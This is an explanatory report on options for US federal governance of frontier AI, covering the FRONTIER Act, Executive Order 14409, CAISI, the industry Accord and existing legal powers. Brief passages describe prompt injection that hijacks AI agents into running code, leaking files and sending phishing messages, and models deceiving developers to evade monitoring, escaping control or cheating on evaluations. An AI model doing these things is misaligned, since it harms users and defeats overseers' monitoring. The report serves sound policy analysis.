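# How the US federal government could be organised to govern frontier AI models

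## What would a federal structure for frontier AI have to do?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology, though its developer did not design it specifically for any of these tasks. In the United States, a handful of private companies build frontier models. The federal government has dealt with these companies mostly through voluntary testing, partnerships and existing powers, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. During 2026, officials, legislators and the companies argued over whether the government needs a more deliberate approach, and which part of government should carry it out.

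### Which models, and which companies

Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and two are in circulation. One comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it is not law. The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Thirty thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need between five and six weeks to reach that threshold if they ran continuously.

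The other definition is based on ability. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category of "covered frontier model" for models that pass a threshold of cyber capability in classified tests. Ability is what people worry about, but it has to be measured first, and the order's tests cover only cyber. Operations are easier to count, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer of them, and the bill would let officials raise the threshold but never lower it.

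Cost is the main reason so few companies are involved. The bill's top tier covers developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The tier below starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Each higher tier carries all the duties of the lower ones, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Expertise is concentrated in the same places as money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), two of whom once held senior AI posts in government, write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that people who can test these models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource of all.

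### The risks that people put forward

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the phrase suggests. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Help that anyone could find publicly elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in share prices.

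Evidence for these risks is uneven, but for cyberattack it is fairly concrete. Anthropic's model Mythos was able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that this was apparently why the White House began to consider reviewing models before release. Loesel opposes such a review, so he has no motive to exaggerate the finding.

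The public argument about biological and chemical weapons relies much more on forecasts. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting and cites bioweapons as one reason, but he acknowledges that the catastrophic effects were still theoretical as of August 2026. He adds that the capabilities were already real, "especially in cyber".

AI systems that act outside their instructions are a broader category. The better-documented cases involve AI agents, which browse the web, run code and manage files with little supervision. An attacker can hide commands in an ordinary email or web page, and the agent then follows them instead of its user's instructions. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* cites research in which hijacked agents ran unauthorised code, leaked sensitive files and sent phishing messages to the victim's contacts.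 The FRONTIER Act also covers a less documented case, in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring.

### Where a federal body gets its power

A federal office can do only what a law or a superior lets it do. The firmest basis for its powers is a statute, which only Congress can undo. Congress can use a statute to create an agency, require private companies to hand over information and penalise those that refuse. Statutes are hard to pass, though. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who advocates stronger rules, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so with 56 seats even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so it would need eleven Republicans in the Senate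 and up to forty in the House.

An executive order is quicker than legislation. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order, which is a written directive from the President, has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated to him. When someone challenges the President's authority to act at all, courts use a scheme from the 1952 case on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Under that scheme, the President's power is greatest where Congress has authorised the act, uncertain where Congress has been silent and weakest where Congress has legislated the other way. Orders are well suited to coordination because one agency cannot by itself bind another. An agency that wants the whole executive branch to follow a policy has to persuade the President to sign a directive.

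A President can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes how four presidents in a row reversed one another between 1992 and 2009 on the notices about union membership that federal contractors must give their workers.

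Below the President, most power is delegated within departments. Congress gives authority to a department's head, who passes parts of it to a bureau or an official. The FRONTIER Act would add an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. A department head can also reshape an office that has no statute of its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this when he turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, as the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up its own AI task force, as Engadget reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

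A federal structure would also need money, which Congress normally provides in two steps. It first passes an authorization, which permits spending up to a limit, and then a separate law called an appropriation, which provides the money. An office can wait years between the two. Sexton asks Congress to authorize at least $100 million a year for CAISI, but authorization alone would not give CAISI any money. The President cannot use an executive order to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested funds for one in its budget for fiscal year 2027.

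### The basic kinds of body

A White House office is closest to the President. It can call departments together and settle their disputes, but it tends to have few staff and little direct power over private companies. A later President can dissolve it unless Congress has written it into law. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy, belongs in this category. CBS News reported its creation in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

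A bureau within a department has career staff, a place in the budget and whatever legal powers its secretary delegates. One example is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. A bureau's work continues from one administration to the next, though its priorities follow the secretary's.

An independent commission, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, is outside the departments. Its members serve fixed terms and decide by vote, which makes the commission somewhat independent of the President but usually slower to act. Only Congress can create one with regulatory powers.

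An interagency committee brings together officials who keep their own budgets and authorities. It costs little to set up, but it stalls when its members disagree unless somebody above them can settle the dispute.

The last kind, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), is a privately run laboratory that works for a sponsoring agency under long-term contract, such as the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The Federation of American Scientists proposes one for AI at the Commerce Department in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, arguing that such laboratories combine the flexibility of a private employer with a public mission. An FFRDC can test a model and advise on it, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

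### Seven tasks

Whatever mix of bodies the government chooses, between them they have to do seven things:

1. know what is being built;
2. test it;
3. set standards;
4. decide on release or restriction;
5. respond to incidents;
6. share information across agencies, including secret information;
7. answer to Congress, the courts and the public.

Existing proposals cover parts of this list. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that an enlarged CAISI evaluate advanced models and coordinate the response to a crisis. The tasks are worth separating because each requires different people and legal powers.

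If a federal office waits for companies to submit models, a company could finish training one in March and use it in-house until September before telling anyone outside. To know what is being built, the office needs analysts who can interpret indirect signs such as chip purchases and electricity demand. The America First Policy Institute thinks that a small office tracking the growth of computing could have foreseen the industry's energy shortage years ahead. But these signs reveal little about what a particular model can do. To learn that, the government needs either the legal power to demand reports or the company's consent. Nguyen and colleagues would include access to internal, unreleased systems in multiyear agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw it.

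Testing requires people with different skills, who can get a model to reveal its most dangerous capabilities. To learn whether a model could break into a bank, testers might build a mock network, give the model hacking tools, switch off its safeguards and let it try many times. This work depends on access to the model, which companies currently grant at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the science is also immature. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they reach the top score, testers often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

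Before a test score can be used to regulate a model, someone has to decide which scores are too high. Under the FRONTIER Act, the standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help a novice grow a pathogen, but has no special authority to say how many new medicines would make up for that. Such choices suit rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final rule. Nguyen and colleagues would separate writing safety specifications from testing, and would allow no industry funding for the specification work.

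To restrict a model, an official must have the power to bind the company and be willing to take responsibility for the result. On 12 June 2026 the government used an export-control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company had bypassed the model's safeguards. According to Sexton, the decision was not based on a systematic evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, describes that month's interventions as a de facto licensing scheme. Sexton also sees a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which would not require anyone, inside or outside government, to judge before a model's release whether it should be released.

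Incidents require a faster response. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a Saturday night, the government needs duty officers, forensic investigators and an official with authority to act before Monday. Under the bill, a licensed private auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, even if it was still in development. Three days may be fast enough for reporting a flaw in a company's procedures, but it is a long time when weights have been stolen.

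Suppose a civilian tester finds that a model is unusually good at attacking one type of industrial controller, while an intelligence agency knows that a foreign state is looking for ways to attack the same type. Neither would see the danger without the other's information. To combine what they know, the government needs people with clearances, secure computers and a rule on who may tell whom. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting three tiers of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, findings shared only with the developer, and classified details. They also warn that an office with early access to every company's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

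Finally, a federal structure would have to explain its decisions. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and Sexton complains that it neither gave reasons nor described what had made the model safe. Who makes a decision also affects how it can be challenged in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, companies and citizens can ask a court to review an agency's actions. The Supreme Court has held that the President's own actions are not directly reviewable under that Act, as Richards notes, so a challenger has to sue the officials who carry them out.

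Some of these tasks conflict. A company will speak more freely to a tester who cannot pull its product from the market. Keeping a finding secret protects it but also withholds it from the public. An office that both writes a standard and tests against it has a reason to report that the standard works.

### The case against building anything new

Many people think the federal government already has what it needs to govern frontier AI. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published in March, says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. One sensible reason is that medical regulators already understand the harm a bad diagnosis can do and banking regulators understand fraud, whereas a general AI agency would have to learn both fields from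 scratch. Criminal law also applies, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In addition, six AI companies have promised to police themselves under the Accord, a voluntary agreement they signed in September. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance.

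Loesel adds the political argument that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. A government that now demands guardrails against cyberweapons could later demand that a model agree with federal policy. His example is China, where the government began in 2022 by asking platforms to register their algorithms, and regulators later withheld approval until a model's answers suited them ideologically. Loesel would keep to voluntary testing at CAISI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted since 2024 and which other developers joined in May 2026.

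Criminal law punishes acts after they happen, so it does little about a model that has not yet harmed anyone. It is also unclear whom a prosecutor would charge if a model acted against everyone's instructions. Sector regulators encounter a model only once someone uses it in their sector. Voluntary testing has a better record, but companies can decline it, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in the current arrangement. Self-policing does not yet have a record to judge.

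Hardly anyone in this debate wants the government to know less about frontier models, so the two camps are closer than they sound. Loesel's plan needs a competent federal testing centre, and the White House itself asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand these models. The camps disagree about whether an official may demand access to a model or stop its release. Loesel fears the power to stop releases, and even Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, concedes that this administration or a later one could use authority over releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

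## Which federal bodies hold which powers today?

As of December 2026, no federal official has a general power to demand access to a frontier model or to stop a company from releasing one. Several agencies have narrower powers that can apply to such a model, and others test models with the companies' consent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which these agencies usually have either the staff to evaluate a model or the power to give a company orders, but not both. Executive Order 14409 is the administration's main attempt so far to bring the two together.

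### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gives joint responsibility to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies and services such as power and water.

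These officials must consult the White House Chief of Staff, the President's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce. They consult the Chief of Staff through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy for the President, and the Secretary through NIST, the measurement agency that includes CAISI. The text of the order published by the White House does not mention CAISI.

In outline, a developer that suspects its unfinished model is unusually good at hacking could ask the government to check. Testers would run the model through classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director would decide whether it passes the threshold for a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, and might include a company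 that runs power stations and wants to find weaknesses in its software before an attacker does.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If partners received a model a month before the public did, the government could have it two months before the public.

Before designating a model, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department. Commerce is not on that list, so its agency NIST has a say in how the government designs the tests but no guaranteed say in whether a particular model passes the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI. It adds that foreign developers may face objections at home if they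 submit their models to an American spy agency.

Accounts differ on how much the order changed before Trump signed it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that an earlier draft had a 90-day review, and that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying releases. He also wrote that the framework should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that the only change was an earlier deadline for the vulnerability clearinghouse, a different part of the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, replied that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent's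 account looks incomplete, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also says the review period was cut from 90 days to 30.

The threshold is secret, partly because the NSA is involved and partly because, as Asia Society explains, publishing it could reveal what the government knows about attacking and defending computer systems. As a result, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published simple thresholds for sensitive products, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar system for AI, with a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by secret tests. The screen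 would probably catch some harmless models, but developers would know whether it covered theirs.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The disclaimer does not affect powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves, including the power over exports that the government used against Fable 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation could not sue under the order.

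Ropes & Gray expects that the voluntary process could become obligatory in practice. Once most large developers take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. De Mooy thinks the process already depended on that pressure in its first eight weeks, when companies probably judged that resisting would harm them more than complying.

Section 2 of the order provides for the clearinghouse, which Treasury leads in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. It is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that reported ones are real, and get patches to the organisations that need them most urgently. Treasury is an unusual choice because it has not traditionally had a major role in AI and Bessent's staff is small. However, Asia Society notes that the department is close to the President, and Bessent had already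 brought AI companies together with the largest banks, which he says have the strongest cybersecurity departments.

### What the agencies have delivered

CISA acted first, issuing a binding operational directive on 10 June. This is a compulsory instruction to civilian federal agencies, of the kind the order had called for. CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and to put off less serious ones. The directive does not apply to contractors, but the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that agencies must review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems. Within a week, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave its vendors until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules. Private companies that want to keep selling cloud services to the government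 must therefore follow rules similar to those for agencies.

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July, and the White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. A senior official told reporters it was meant to prevent wasted effort on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities", after which engineers from government and industry would decide what to fix first. Much of the software at issue is open-source, and its maintainers are often volunteers without the time or money to secure it (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

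Gold Eagle, the White House initiative to coordinate work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, can't order anyone to fix them. The White House (2026) says it relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources" and names Treasury, Homeland Security and the War Department as participants. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. A month later, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could still help organisations decide what to patch first.

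The testing framework is harder to judge. On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration planned to discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But officials did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and they declined to say who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

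Outsiders therefore have only the White House's word that the framework is complete. It may leave open questions that matter a great deal to developers. De Mooy asks when the 30 days begin, on what grounds officials can extend them, and what happens when they run out. She would then let the developer release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. She also reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access to models under the informal process, with no published criteria for choosing them. Being chosen could be worth a lot of money, since early access to the strongest model gives a bank or a software company an advantage over its competitors.

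### The Super Intelligence Force

The June order assigned work to agencies. In October Trump added a group above them. He announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) on 4 October, five days after signing an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It has four leaders, whom Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists:

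- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer and its under secretary for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central human resources office.

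The force reports directly to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump assigned it to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

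It is unclear whether the force has its own budget or staff, or whether Trump signed a formal document to create it. The duties he announced all involve coordination, and none would let the force give orders to a company. Its leaders keep the powers of their own offices, which don't depend on the force. Ferguson's FTC can investigate a company, and Kupor can make it easier for agencies to hire specialists.

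None of the four comes from Treasury, CISA or Commerce. Clayton and Michael have some connection to the NSA, which is both an intelligence agency and part of the War Department, but neither runs it. So the people coordinating federal AI policy are not the people the June order made responsible for frontier models, and it isn't clear who would prevail if they disagreed about a model.

### The Accord

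The White House has also asked the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and calls for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that prevent it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
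2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of its measures becoming law "over time". Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without explaining what it would do.

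CNA reported that members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and set dates for some of these steps. By 31 December 2026, when the internal teams and auditors are due, each company is also to announce a process for implementing the internal controls. It is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Having the board committee meet by that date is only an aim.

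The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor hired in December would at first have no agreed standards to audit against. The standards will be the companies' own, and the audit results go to the company's board. None of the four layers requires a company to show an audit to the government, so the Accord may make companies more careful without any federal official learning the results.

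The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could cause antitrust problems, since competitors who agree on how to build their products may be restricting competition. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

### Powers that already bind companies

The strongest power the government has used on a frontier model comes from a trade law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the government restrict exports of commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can require a licence for a whole class of products. It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence,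 without first publishing a rule and inviting public comment.

Export law can affect a model on American servers because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The order against Fable 5 relied on the Export Administration Regulations and barred foreign nationals from using the model. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign nationals may have to switch a model off for everyone. It is less clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because Congress wrote the law mainly for goods, software and technical information.

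Export controls are licensing in the full sense, because exporting without a required licence is a crime. Companies have few safeguards. Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review, although a company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Because export controls govern who receives a technology, they are poorly suited to a model whose main danger comes from American users or from the model's own behaviour.

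The FTC's powers cover domestic users too. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that affects their choices, for example by advertising that an auditor has approved safeguards that no auditor has looked at. The FTC could therefore enforce parts of the Accord indirectly if a company made false public claims about its compliance. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

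Under section 6(b) of the same Act, the FTC can order companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. This is probably the closest current law comes to a general power to find out what AI companies are doing. However, Congress designed the FTC to protect consumers and competition. It can investigate a misleading claim about a model, but it has no classified laboratory to test what the model can do.

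Officials can also influence AI companies through government purchasing, because a vendor that wants the business has to accept the terms. A national security memorandum of June 2026 directs defence and intelligence agencies to bring in models from several vendors, and to ensure that nobody can disable or modify a system the military depends on without prior approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that eight AI companies agreed in May to put their technology on the War Department's classified networks.

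Officials can also use purchasing decisions to punish companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved when Trump signed the June order, according to Tom's Hardware. An executive order of July 2025 prevents the government from using AI models with "ideological biases". Although the order covers only models the government uses, it is a step towards the demand Loesel fears, that models agree with federal policy.

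De Mooy also mentions the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. She thinks it is the only existing way the government could force a company to hand over a model for the review.

The Energy Department's laboratories can't compel companies to do anything, but they have information that no one else can test against. US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, so private testers can't check a model's answers against real designs. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, has worked with the laboratories to test Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment for knowledge that would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society describes these as the only classified evaluations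 of frontier models that the government had run as an ongoing practice. The department and Anthropic also developed a classifier that flags dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group.

### The bodies against the seven tasks

The table compares these bodies across the seven tasks of a federal structure. "By consent" means that a body depends on a company's cooperation, and "binding" means that it can compel a company. "By contract" applies only to companies that sell to the government, directly or through a contractor. The accountability column leaves out the ordinary congressional oversight that applies to every agency.

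| Body | Know what is being built | Test | Set standards | Decide on release or restriction | Respond to incidents | Share information | Answer for decisions | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | By consent | By consent | – | – | By consent | By consent | – | Executive Order 14409 |
| NSA | By consent | By consent | Secret threshold | – | By consent | By consent | – | Executive Order 14409 |
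| CISA | By consent | By consent | Civilian agencies only | – | By consent | By consent | – | Executive Order 14409; federal information security law for directives |
| CAISI | By consent | By consent | Voluntary | – | – | By consent | – | Commerce Secretary's authority; agreements with companies |
| BIS | Binding, exports only | – | Binding, exports only | Binding, exports only | – | – | Limited court review | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
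| FTC | Binding | – | Case by case | Binding, for unfair or deceptive practices | Binding, after the event | – | Court review | Federal Trade Commission Act, sections 5 and 6(b) |
| Energy Department laboratories | – | By consent, nuclear risks | – | – | – | By consent | – | Atomic Energy Act of 1954; agreements with companies |
| War Department as buyer | By contract | By contract | By contract | By contract | – | – | Court review | Procurement law; June 2026 memorandum |
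| SIF | – | – | – | – | – | Coordinates | Report due about February 2027 | Presidential announcement |

The release column contains the fewest powers. Six of the nine bodies have none, and the other three can act only on specific grounds. If tests showed that a model could help an American user attack an American hospital, none of the nine would have a clear power to keep it off the market for that reason. BIS could try to use export controls, as it did in June, but it would have to present the problem as one of foreign access.

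The federal government has less capacity to respond to incidents than the table's entries suggest. Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, and the FTC can investigate after consumers have suffered harm. No body in the table has the job of responding when someone steals a model's weights or an AI agent breaks out of a test, and none of these powers requires companies to report such events routinely. Accountability is also weak. The bodies that do most of the testing do not have to publish an explanation of their results, and administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public evaluation reports.

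Too many federal bodies have a claim to testing AI models, at least for cyber risks. The June order gives the work jointly to Treasury, the NSA and CISA, although CAISI has the most experience of it. Sources differ on who is in charge. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the benchmarks and Treasury first for the voluntary framework, while Ropes & Gray describe the whole group as led by the NSA. Asia Society reports that the National Cyber Director's office has made "a major power play" to lead on frontier models, although its natural focus is defending networks. Too few bodies have a claim to testing for biological risks. The June order does not cover them, and the Energy Department's classified tests deal with nuclear and radiological weapons.

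The Commerce Department has both technical expertise and the power to restrict a model, but in separate offices. CAISI can test a model but has no authority to restrict it. Export restrictions are up to BIS, which has no staff dedicated to testing models. The June order does not require BIS to consult CAISI before acting, so whether it does depends on the Secretary of Commerce.

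## What is CAISI, and what can it do?

CAISI is the federal government's main centre for testing commercial AI models. Its researchers measure what a model can do and report the results to the developer, to other agencies and sometimes to the public. Congress has never passed a law giving CAISI duties or powers, so its work depends on companies' consent and on the support of the Commerce Secretary.

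### History and leadership

The Biden administration set up the centre within NIST in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The institute was supposed to lead federal work on making AI safe and trustworthy, including evaluating advanced models, according to MeriTalk.

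Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. A few days earlier, he had told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, adding "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing. It also took on work related to international competition, such as comparing American models with foreign ones, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and opposing foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

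In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: two on spreading American AI at home and abroad, one on tracking competition with China, and two on security. The centre's daily work probably changed less than this list suggests. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the centre into law, said that the centre had "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

CAISI got its third name in autumn 2026, after President Trump's order on the term "super intelligence". It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out largely the same mission as in 2025, with the new term inserted.

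CAISI is almost certainly still part of NIST, although reports differ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November carried by ABC News, describes it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". But the same story mentions a parent institute whose head is also CAISI's acting director, and NIST was still calling CAISI "NIST's Center" in mid-November. Some CAISI officials have also begun reporting informally to the White House.

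CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

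It isn't clear why Fall left. Most accounts describe a resignation, but Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain both departures by 1 September.

CAISI has kept its strong technical reputation despite these changes. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on getting models to do what people intend. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in the summer that testing and research were continuing much as before.

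### How an evaluation works

CAISI evaluates American companies' models under voluntary agreements. It reached agreements first with OpenAI and Anthropic, and later with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three later agreements, without giving a reason. Outsiders therefore have little information about what each company has promised.

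The company then gives CAISI access to the model, in some cases before its public release. Developers usually protect a model in two ways. They train the model itself to refuse certain requests (model-level safeguards), and they run separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous questions or answers (system-level safeguards).

For some tests, developers switch off the system-level safeguards. If a filter blocks a request for attack code, testers learn very little about whether the model can write code that works. In an evaluation published in July 2026, CAISI tested two models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI without these filters. One of the Anthropic models was Mythos Preview, which the company had initially offered only to selected organisations.

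CAISI did not remove the model-level safeguards, so the models could still refuse tasks they were able to do. It also used the American models through cloud services rather than on its own computers. Under this arrangement the developer keeps the weights, which lowers the risk that someone will steal them from the government, but the developer can also end CAISI's access.

The tests are mostly sets of tasks with answers that a computer can check. A model might have to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or repair a fault in someone else's software. CAISI runs the model on each task and counts how often it succeeds. Its researchers have also written about models that cheat on evaluations, for example by finding a way to score highly without doing the task.

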